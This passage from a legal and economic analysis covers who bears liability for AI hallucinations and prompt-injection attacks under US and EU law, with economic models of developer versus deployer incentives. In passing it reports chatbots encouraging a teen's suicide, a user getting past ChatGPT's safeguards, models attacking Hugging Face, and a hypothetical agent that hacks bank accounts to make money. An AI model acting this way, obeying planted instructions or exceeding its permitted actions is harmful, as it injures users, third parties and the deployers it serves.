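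A Georgia court decided a case of this kind in May 2025. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds: the journalist hadn't believed the story, ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong, and Walters hadn't shown what a more careful developer would have done. The judge also refused to treat releasing a model known to make mistakes as careless in itself. This is one trial court's decision, and defamation has its own rules, but the reasoning would apply to any weakness that developers can reduce but not eliminate.

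With prompt injection, the developer can also blame the attacker. Courts often excuse a defendant when a third party's crime led to the harm, but only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. Developers would have difficulty arguing that they couldn't foresee these attacks, because they publish their own measurements of how often the attacks succeed. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would let such a suit proceed, though they note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. States may well divide over AI in the same way.

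English law also relies on negligence here. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects disputes over causation because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, but it doubts that uncertainty alone will excuse a company that fell short of ordinary standards of care.

### Product liability when nobody has a safer design

American product liability law is stricter than negligence in some respects, but it applies only to products. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts mostly didn't count software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. A federal court in Florida departed from that approach in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, but not where they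 concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this suit and several similar ones, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

The distinction between design and ideas matters for hallucinations. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to treat *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* as a defective product after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished the book from those charts, which it compared to a compass. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom is like the book because its error consists of words. But people also use the chatbot as an instrument, and the error comes from how the developer trained it. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is an easier case for product liability, because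 the complaint is about what the software did.

If the software is a product, the victim usually has to show that its design was defective. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law often guide judges, moved the test for defective design closer to negligence in 1998. Under the 1998 test, the victim must generally identify a reasonable alternative design that would have "reduced or avoided" the foreseeable risk.

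The word "reduced" helps people harmed by an unfixable vulnerability, because they only have to find a model that obeys planted instructions less often at a reasonable cost, not one that never obeys them. They can show the jury a competitor's safer model, unless the developer they are suing already makes the safest one.

Even when a better model exists, the plaintiff has to prove that it would have prevented this particular loss. In the running example, each deployer suffers 50 successful attacks a year, and a model with a 2% success rate instead of 5% would have stopped 30 of them. If a court has only these averages, there is a 60% chance that any one loss was avoidable. That meets the usual standard of "more likely than not", so all 50 victims would win. If the better model's success rate were 3%, it would have stopped 20 attacks, the chance would be 40%, and none of the victims would win.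 An improvement that prevents fewer than half of the attacks could therefore be well worth its cost and still create no liability for a developer that ignores it. Plaintiffs might avoid this problem by replaying the actual attack against the safer model, but models don't always respond to the same text in the same way, and the defendant may be the only one with a complete record of the attack.

Some states give plaintiffs an easier route. In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, a plaintiff can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The plaintiff doesn't have to present a better design, though the developer can still present evidence that none was feasible. Consumers who have read for years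 that chatbots make things up may also have low expectations, which would weaken the first argument.

### Products that cannot be made safe

An older doctrine seems to fit these weaknesses almost exactly. Comment k, part of the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law, covers products that are "quite incapable of being made safe" in the present state of human knowledge, which lawyers call "unavoidably unsafe". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injuries but prevented a dreadful death. Under the comment, a seller who properly prepares such a product and properly warns of its risks isn't strictly liable for the harm it causes.

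A developer could argue that a language model is unavoidably unsafe under comment k because nobody can separate its instructions from its data. If a court agreed, the residual risk would stay with the victims, as it does under negligence. But courts have applied comment k mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. Also, a person who receives a vaccine is protected by it and can weigh the warning before accepting it, while an employee whose records an AI agent leaks from a company's mailbox didn't choose the agent and may get no benefit from it.

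The doctrine also doesn't excuse risks that the seller could have avoided. Some courts therefore examine each drug separately to see whether a safer one could have done the same job. If a court examined models this way, a developer whose model had a 5% attack success rate couldn't call the whole 5% unavoidable when a competitor had reached 2%.

In other product cases too, a product can be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. A warning is the one precaution still available when the design can't be improved, and it costs very little. It works best for errors that users can check for themselves, and it doesn't protect outsiders, who never read it. The 1998 summary therefore says that a warning generally doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

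A warning can also make the person who received it responsible for the loss. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by those cases. The judge held the lawyers to their professional duty to check what they filed.

### When the victim loses only money

In the running example, a successful attack costs $20,000, and nobody is hurt. Most American courts would not let the victim recover that money in a negligence or product liability suit, because the economic-loss rule generally bars claims for purely financial harm, without injury or damage to other property. One justification for the rule is that a buyer and a seller can divide financial risks in their contract. The other is that one mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of strangers.

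The first justification is reasonable for a deployer, which has a contract with the developer and could in principle negotiate. It doesn't apply to a supplier that never dealt with the developer and whose payment the deployer's agent sent to a thief. The rule also takes effect before a court considers whether the design could have been safer, so a developer that carelessly ignored a known defence may escape liability for the financial loss, just like one that did everything possible.

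There are exceptions. Many states let people recover when a business carelessly gives them false information for use in their own transactions. Defamation and fraud also cover harm that isn't physical. Privacy statutes cover some leaks of personal records. California, for instance, lets residents claim damages set by statute, originally $100 to $750 each, when a business's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes certain personal data. The defendant is usually the deployer that held the data, and it owes nothing under this provision if its security was reasonable.

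Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend negligence to economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. A human hacker would be liable for taking the money. But the model isn't a legal person, and neither its user nor its developer intended a theft, so the victim may be unable to sue anyone successfully. Ramakrishnan's proposal would let the victim sue the developer for negligence. It would also cover some prompt injections, such as one that makes an agent send a stranger's money to a thief. It probably wouldn't cover what looks like an honest mistake about a price.

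### Section 230 and newer statutes

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most suits over what their users post, because it bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have not settled whether it protects the developer of a chatbot, because the model composes its own sentences from other people's text. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that generates content goes beyond selecting what others have written and so might not be protected, but his remark was not a ruling. A developer has a better claim to protection when its chatbot quotes a web page word for word than when it invents an accusation.

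Section 230 also protects companies less when the complaint is about a product's design. Hyperdimensional mentions a suit against Snap, brought after deaths in high-speed crashes, over a filter that displayed users' speed. A federal appeals court let the families sue in 2021 because they were challenging Snap's own feature, not anyone's post. A victim of prompt injection could similarly argue that the complaint is about the agent's design, which let it obey the attacker's email. Where the immunity does apply, it holds however easily the company could have prevented the harm, so it removes the legal incentive to fix even the fixable part of the problem.

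Legislatures have started to add rules specifically for AI. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) reports that state laws from 2025 and 2026 created new private rights to sue. One California statute, in force since January 2026, lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that lack required safeguards, such as a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *GenAI creates realistic audiovisual content* (2026) describes many recent deepfake statutes, mainly about sexual images, elections and celebrity performances. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

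Another California law, AB 316, is more relevant to unfixable vulnerabilities. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 leaves other defences alone, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can still argue that no reasonable developer could have prevented what the model did. Utah has a similar but narrower rule for breaches of its consumer protection law.

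California also has a law, SB 53, that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can impose penalties, but the law gives victims no new right to sue. A court could still use a developer's published framework as evidence of what the developer considered reasonable.

### The suits against chatbot makers

Early AI lawsuits were largely over copyright. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors the largest in copyright history. But the dispute was over how Anthropic obtained its training material, which a developer can choose to do differently, so it gives developers no reason to reduce hallucinations or prompt injections.

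Lawsuits over harm that models do to people are newer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes the worst incidents as growing more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods. The family of Zane Shamblin brought a similar suit that November. In response to the Raines' suit, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. OpenAI had also publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In a negligence case, such an admission makes it easier to show that the harm was foreseeable, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI could have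 prevented it.

Other plaintiffs never used the product. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan* (November 2026) reported on a suit by James Gates, who says he began to suspect his wife of trying to poison him after finding a handwritten list of substances and doses. If ChatGPT helped draft the poisoning plan, the court will have to decide what a developer owes to the intended victim of its user, a question that every successful jailbreak for a violent purpose will raise.

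A week later, California sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and on other companies. The state accuses OpenAI of developing a dangerous product (Novak Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). The attacks came to light as one company after another disclosed alarming behaviour by its own systems (Ortutay, 2026, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*). State attorneys general often sue under statutes that allow penalties and court orders without proof of a private person's injury, so the economic-loss rule can be less of an obstacle for them than for the companies attacked.

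Also in November, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. That would limit the developers' activity level, which ordinary negligence suits rarely do. This suit and the California suit are both only weeks old.

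Carolino (2026), in *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*, reports that the consulting firm J.S. Held sees litigation shifting from how companies built their systems to how those systems behave in use. If this continues, courts will have to decide what a developer owes for failures it can't rule out. Many cases will end before a court decides this, because defendants can settle, as Character.AI and Google did after losing most of their motion to dismiss.

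### Deployers and the words of their chatbots

Courts have had less trouble with companies whose chatbots mislead customers. The best-known case involves Air Canada. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors* (2026) notes that a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In February 2024, the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$800, including interest and fees.

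Air Canada could have taken an obvious, inexpensive precaution by checking the chatbot's answers against its own published policy. A deployer of a modern model might check thoroughly and still find that one answer in ten thousand is wrong. Moffatt won under a rule that required him to show carelessness, so the decision doesn't settle who is liable for errors that remain despite careful checking. It is also a small-claims ruling that binds no other court.

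Contract law is harsher on such a deployer. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a binding contract for a business even if no person reviewed the deal. If a deployer's agent offers a customer a price and the customer accepts in good faith, the deployer may have to honour it however careful it was, which resembles strict liability for one kind of error. A court could still release the deployer if the customer must have realised the price was a mistake.

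### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that older products stay under the old law, though a later substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. Developers replace their models every few months, so the new rules should soon cover most AI products on sale in Europe.

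Article 4 of the EU's Product Liability Directive includes software in the definition of a product. Recital 13 of the preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes. The directive applies whether customers download the software or use it over the internet. Hyperdimensional says Europe's software liability rules don't apply to AI systems, but this seems to confuse the directive with a separate, AI-specific proposal that the EU dropped.

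A deployer that builds a model into its own product is the manufacturer of that product, and the model's developer may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* explains that several companies can be jointly liable for the same damage, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Article 11 of the directive gives the developer a defence if the defect came from the deployer's design of the finished product or from the deployer's instructions, as might be the case if the deployer gave an agent needlessly broad permissions. Article 15 prevents either company from using a contract to escape its liability to the victim.

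Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim doesn't have to present a better design. A European court could therefore hold a developer liable for a weakness that nobody knows how to remove, while an American court applying the 1998 test generally would not. But the directive doesn't cover every accident, and much will depend on what judges think the public is entitled to expect from an AI agent. Developers will argue that they warned everyone that no agent is immune to prompt injection. This argument is limited by the preamble, which states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

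Under Article 13, a developer also can't reduce its liability for a defective product by blaming a third party who contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the developer's liability, so a user who approved a suspicious payment without reading the confirmation might recover less.

### Known risks and later updates

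Article 11 excuses a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This development-risk defence has generally protected firms from side effects that nobody could have known about. It probably doesn't cover prompt injection or hallucination, because developers already know about both weaknesses, and the defence depends on whether a defect could be discovered, not whether it can be fixed.

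A developer could reply that it couldn't have discovered the wording that fooled its model. Germany's highest civil court rejected a similar argument in 1995, under the earlier directive, after a reusable mineral-water bottle exploded and injured a child. The bottler said that no available inspection could have found the hairline crack. The industry knew, however, that reused bottles could have such cracks. The court held that the defence covers unknown dangers, not known ones that a manufacturer can't detect in an individual item. A planted instruction resembles the crack, since developers know that some will get through but can't tell which. Courts in other member states don't have to follow the German decision, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts already differ on the development-risk defence.

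The directive also extends a manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale. Normally a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes this exemption when the defect comes from software, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps control for as long as it sells access. If somebody finds a better defence against prompt injection, a developer that doesn't apply it to models already in use may become liable. However, under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

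Victims will find it easier to prove their claims than under the old law. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation among the changes. A court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses an order to disclose evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. EUbusiness adds that the rules lighten the burden of proof when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These provisions would help people who can't see a model's internal records.

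### What the directive leaves out

These advantages help only people whose losses are listed in Article 6. The article covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, along with damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for business and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. According to the preamble, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves.

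None of the losses in the running example would qualify. A company whose agent sends $20,000 to a thief isn't an individual, and its loss is purely financial. An employee whose records leak has suffered a breach of privacy, but the leak didn't destroy or corrupt the data. If the same agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim. The directive therefore offers much stronger protection against chatbots that contribute to injuries than against agents that mishandle money and files.

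The employee may have a claim, usually against the deployer, under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a successful hack doesn't by itself show that a company's security was inadequate, but that the company has to prove its security was appropriate. This is in effect negligence with the burden of proof reversed, so the employee still bears the residual risk if the deployer was careful.

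Victims of hallucinations face a further obstacle, because recital 13 says that information isn't a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the developer would argue that it had supplied information, and the victim would argue that the software had malfunctioned. The victim's argument is reasonable, since the directive now names software as a product and a newspaper, unlike a chatbot, doesn't compute its advice. No court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

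Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's open-source model into a commercial product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the volunteer isn't. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services. If it does, the deployer will be liable for weaknesses that only the developer could have reduced in training.

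The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept each country's negligence rules but made them easier for victims to use. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's output. This could have helped people with financial losses wherever national law compensates such losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. People with these losses must still prove their cases under national law, which differs across the 27 member states.

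Some EU countries won't write the Product Liability Directive into national law on time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no known public progress towards legislation in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain by mid-2026. A directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so victims in a country that is late may have to rely on the old law until its parliament acts. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reports that most other countries are staying close to the directive's text.

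### Who gets sued

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deepfakes and copyright have so far dominated the record of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits it studied. Companies that merely use AI in their business barely appear in that record.

This seems to contradict a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that deployers carry most of the risk. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. AAP (2026) gives a third count of 426 cases, so there is no standard definition of an AI lawsuit.

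The two findings can both be true. When an agent sends its own deployer's money to a thief, the deployer loses the money without being sued. It may also have no claim against the developer, because of the economic-loss rule or its contract. Such losses never become lawsuits, so a count of lawsuits understates the risk to deployers.

Other failures are missing from court records too. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared American federal court opinions with a database of AI incidents. About 26% of the incidents were in a category for safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems, which had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Hallucinations and hijacked agents would mostly belong in that category. Federal opinions are an incomplete sample, since many injury suits are in state courts and most cases settle. Even so, this record gives developers little reason to expect a judgment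 over an ordinary malfunction.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most of the incidents it analysed hurt people who hadn't interacted with the system, though the paper notes that publicly reported incidents are probably not representative. The person most to blame may be impossible to find. PPC Land's *Most AI harm comes from software not robots* reports that unknown scammers deployed the AI in 15.1% of harmful incidents, compared with 4.6% for OpenAI and 4.2% for Google. A victim who can't identify the scammer has some reason to sue the developer instead, if the law provides a claim.

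This may be starting to change. AAP reported that product liability claims over generative AI output emerged as a new category in the second quarter of 2026, after hardly featuring in the first. Liability for financial losses is likely to remain harder to assign. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes disputes over such losses among model developers, data providers, system integrators and users.

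The table shows who would likely pay for common kinds of harm, assuming that no contract or insurance policy shifts the loss and that any attacker has disappeared.

| Harm | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends its deployer's money to a thief | Deployer | Deployer |
| An agent leaks a stranger's records | Deployer if its security was unreasonable, otherwise the stranger | Deployer unless it proves its security was appropriate, otherwise the stranger |
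| A chatbot misstates its deployer's prices or policies | Deployer | Usually the deployer, under national law |
| A user loses money by relying on a false answer | Usually the user | Usually the user |
| A chatbot makes a false accusation against someone | The person accused, unless they prove fault | Depends on national law |
| A chatbot contributes to its user's injury or death | Developer if a court finds carelessness or a defect, otherwise the user or family | Developer if the software was defective, otherwise the user or family |
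| A user jailbreaks a model and injures someone | The user, and the developer if its safeguards were unreasonably weak | The user, and the developer if the model was defective |
| An agent deletes an individual's private files | Usually the individual | Developer, deployer or both if the product was defective |

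## If deployers bear the losses, will they pay developers for safer models?

When an AI agent sends its deployer's money to a thief, the deployer usually bears the loss in both Europe and America. The developer may still have a reason to prevent such losses, because deployers should be willing to pay more for a model that is less vulnerable to attacks. If deployers paid enough for safety, developers would invest in it even without liability.

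The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that two parties who can bargain at no cost will settle on whatever arrangement leaves them best off together, and that the law affects only which of them pays the other. When one firm sells a product to another, they can bargain through the price. Suppose every deployer in the running example has controls. With a 5% attack success rate, a deployer loses an average of 50 cents per task, and with a 2% rate it loses 20 cents. It should therefore pay up to 30 cents more per task for the safer model. Over ten million tasks, the developer could collect up to $3 million for research that costs $2 million.

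Now suppose the law makes the developer liable instead. The developer's expected damages are 50 cents per task without the research and 20 cents with it, and it adds them to the fee. The developer still saves 30 cents per task by doing the research. The deployer's total cost per task is also unchanged, because it pays a higher fee but bears no losses.

### What the bargain requires

Deployers who bear the losses will pay developers for safer models only if they know how safe a model is and how likely they are to be attacked, and can bargain cheaply. They must also be able to pay for the losses, a condition that Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier examined in 2005.

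The argument also covers only losses that fall on a party to the bargain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle. The pedestrian never chose to deal with the vehicle's owner, so had no chance to demand a safer vehicle. Deployers will pay to avoid harming outsiders only if outsiders can make them pay for the harm. If half of the losses in the running example fell on strangers with no claim against anyone, the research would be worth $1.5 million to the deployers, less than it costs.

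Bargaining is harder when many firms have contributed to a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists data providers, model providers, application developers, tool providers and deployers. It points out that the person who approves an agent's last step may be held responsible for an error instead of whoever designed the memory component that caused it. A deployer that wants a safer agent may not know which of these firms to pay.

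Misjudging the risk can be as damaging as being unable to bargain. Suppose deployers believe that 1% of attacks succeed when the true figure is 5%. They expect to lose 10 cents per task instead of 50, so research that stops three-fifths of the successful attacks seems worth 6 cents per task instead of 30. Together they would pay only $600,000 for it, so the developer would not do it. Deployers would also run tasks that aren't worth their true cost.

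Making the developer liable solves this problem even for deployers that have never heard of prompt injection. The developer measures attack success rates before each release, so it can estimate its expected damages and include them in the fee, which then reflects the danger. This also helps deployers who overestimate the risk, perhaps after reading about a major theft, because the developer will bear the losses they fear.

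### When buyers can't see how accurate a model is

Even buyers who understand the risk in general may not know how much a particular developer has done to reduce it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes this problem for an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer, who uses AI to make a decision that could hurt someone else. A deployer that relies on an AI model's output is in the same position.

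The expert chooses between a safe course, which earns nothing and harms nobody, and a risky one, which earns V. With probability q, circumstances are bad, in which case the risky course causes harm H to a third party and the expert loses d in reputation. Before choosing, the expert can ask an AI model whether circumstances are good. With probability p, the AI has sound information and answers correctly. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay k to check the answer, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.

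In one of their examples, V is 4, H is 20, d is 4, q is 0.3, k is 0.2 and m is 0.8. Here the risky course isn't worth taking without advice, so harm occurs only if circumstances are bad, the AI is hallucinating, and the coin toss comes out as "good". If nobody checks, the expected harm is

q × (1 − p) × ½ × H = 3(1 − p).

Raising the AI's accuracy, p, by one percentage point therefore reduces expected harm by 0.03. If the expert checks, they catch four-fifths of the hallucinations, and the expected harm falls to 0.6(1 − p).

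Suppose first that the expert is liable. The expert then bears every consequence of the decision and makes the same choices that would be best for everyone. With these figures, that means ignoring the AI if its accuracy is below about 14%, checking its favourable answers if accuracy is between 14% and 89%, and trusting it without a check above that. (An accuracy of 89% means that about 94% of answers are right, since half of the coin tosses also come out right.)

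The developer, however, invests nothing. Buyers know how accurate the technology is in general, but they can't see what this developer has added. If they expected an improvement and paid extra for it, the developer could take the money and skip the work. Buyers foresee this, so they pay only for the accuracy that every developer can achieve without investing. A high price wouldn't prove the model was better, because a developer that had done nothing could charge it too.

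If the developer is liable, it gains 3 for each unit of accuracy as long as nobody checks the answers, so it invests until another unit would cost more than 3. This is still too little, because a unit of accuracy is worth 4.4 to everyone combined. The developer doesn't gain the remaining 1.4, which is the value of good opportunities that the expert would otherwise reject on the AI's bad advice, because it can't charge for an improvement that nobody sees.

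Making the developer liable also changes how the expert behaves. In this example, an expert who doesn't have to pay damages stops checking, because the possible loss of reputation is too small to justify the effort. An expert with more reputation at stake might keep checking. The developer would then gain only 0.6 from each unit of accuracy, because it doesn't pay for the hallucinations the expert catches. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checking can therefore make a developer cut its investment by more than is efficient.

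But if buyers can see how accurate the AI is, the liable expert will pay for each improvement, so the developer makes every improvement worth its cost. The expert also still checks the answers worth checking. This is Coase's result again, and it holds without making the developer liable.

### Why the better rule changes as AI improves

In the example, if p₀ is the accuracy available to everyone for free, the research needed to reach accuracy p costs 5 × [(1 + p₀)(p − p₀)]², so each improvement becomes more expensive as the technology matures. The table shows the results for two values of p₀. Each cell gives the accuracy the developer chooses, whether the expert checks, and the total gain to everyone after all costs and harm.

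| Who is liable | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, accuracy hidden | 50%, checked, gain 1.12 | 80%, checked, gain 2.04 |
| Developer, accuracy hidden | 63%, unchecked, gain 0.99 | 89%, unchecked, gain 2.19 |
| Developer if the expert checked, otherwise the expert | 53%, checked, gain 1.19 | 82%, checked, gain 2.10 |
| Expert, accuracy visible | 64%, checked, gain 1.33 | 94%, unchecked, gain 2.22 |

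When the AI starts at 50% accuracy, making the expert liable is better than making the developer liable, because half of the answers are hallucinations and a check that catches most of them does more good than a 13-point improvement in the AI. When the AI starts at 80%, there are fewer hallucinations to catch but each check costs the same, so the developer's investment is worth more than the expert's checking. The two rules are equally good at a starting accuracy of about 65%. Above 89%, the expert wouldn't check under either rule, so making the expert liable has no advantage.

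The accuracy at which developers should be liable for everything depends on how much is at stake, so today's AI may not have passed it. If the harm were 200 instead of 20, a liable expert should keep checking until accuracy reached about 99.4%. But De Chiara and colleagues find that developer liability is always better for low-risk decisions, meaning those the expert would sensibly take even without advice. The expert would follow a favourable answer unchecked whoever was liable, so making the expert liable gains nothing and removes the developer's reason to invest.

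It also matters whether checking works. With the figures above, a check that catches fewer than about 11% of hallucinations isn't worth making, and developer liability is then at least as good at every level of accuracy. People can't see hidden instructions, so the case for developer liability would be strong if a deployer's only safeguard against prompt injection were glancing at the inbox. But deployers have more effective controls, such as tighter permissions, and a rule that led them to abandon those controls would be wasteful.

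### Paying the developer's share only if somebody checked

The third row of the table shows a compromise that De Chiara and colleagues call conditional liability. The expert is liable for harm if they didn't check, and the developer is liable if the expert checked but missed the hallucination. This rule resembles the defence against careless deployers in the economics of accident law. Starting from 50%, it is better than either simple rule. The expert checks, and the developer has some reason to invest, though it gains only 0.6 per unit of accuracy.

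The rule works less well as the AI improves. Under it, experts check both to avoid harm and to escape liability, so they keep checking until the AI is about 93% accurate, even though checking stops being worthwhile at 89%. Above 93%, they stop checking and accept liability themselves, so the developer has no reason to improve the AI further. A court could stop requiring checks once they were no longer worthwhile, but it would have to know how accurate the AI was.

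A court would also have to know what the check found. Suppose the expert in this example can prove that a check took place but nobody can prove its result. An expert with little reputation at stake would pay for the check and go ahead even if it revealed a hallucination, because the developer would pay the damages. A company could do much the same by having an employee click "approve" on every step its agent proposes.

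The two sides could also split the damages. The larger the expert's share, the more the expert checks and the less the developer invests. But checking doesn't fall in proportion to the expert's share. With the figures above, an expert who pays half of the damages never checks, because the expected savings are worth less than the effort. The developer would gain 1.5 per unit of accuracy, only half as much as under full liability.

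### How much can deployers see?

Deployers know more about AI models than the experts in this theoretical model do. They can consult Anthropic's published attack success rates or FAR.AI's comparison of competing models, and a developer that improves its score can advertise the improvement.

But a deployer can't tell from the figures how much it will lose, because the same model can be much safer in one product than in another. A deployer whose system doesn't resemble any of the tests has to guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms can be hard to trace to a developer's design choices, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk.

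*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that buyers can't reliably distinguish carefully verified AI output from reckless output, so cheap, unaudited products drive out the careful ones. This seems too strong for a bank whose security team can test a model before buying it. It is more plausible for a small company that can't test models well, and such a company can't learn much from experience either. Each deployer in the running example suffers 50 successful attacks a year with the ordinary model and 20 with the safer one, and would soon notice the difference. A business with a fiftieth as many tasks would expect one successful attack a year with the ordinary model and 0.4 with the safer one. It could easily suffer none in a year with the ordinary model and one in a year with the safer model.

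Hallucinations are somewhat easier to observe, because a company that uses a model every day will come across some of its mistakes. But it will miss mistakes in outputs that nobody checks, and those are the mistakes that cause losses.

### Developers collect only part of what safety is worth

If deployers could see exactly how safe each AI model is, they would pay developers for safer ones, according to De Chiara and colleagues' analysis. But they assume a single developer that can charge its customer the full value of the AI. Business customers usually negotiate and keep some of that value.

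Tsoy studies one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately, after which the firms decide how much to invest in safety themselves and how much to produce. The firms bear all the costs of accidents. If a firm's model has had n units of effective safety training, its cost per unit of output is

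a + b/n^β,

where a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the part that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly it falls. The provider's training helps every firm at once, while a firm's own training helps only that firm but suits its business better.

The provider spends money on safety research before it negotiates the fee. In the negotiation, the firm considers only how much better off it would be with the model than without it. The two divide that benefit according to their bargaining power. If the provider can get half, it gets only half of any increase its research produces, even though it paid the whole cost of the research.

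In the running example, a developer in this position collects $1.5 million of the $3 million that the research would save its customers. The research costs $2 million, so the developer doesn't do it, even though every deployer knows exactly what it would be worth. To cover the cost, the developer would need to collect at least two-thirds of the savings.

A developer that receives only part of the savings from its safety research will reduce its research budget rather than eliminate it, if it can adjust the amount. In the simplified version of Guerra and colleagues' model, the best research budget was $2 million. A developer that receives half of the savings spends about $1.4 million, which raises losses from $2 million to $2.8 million.

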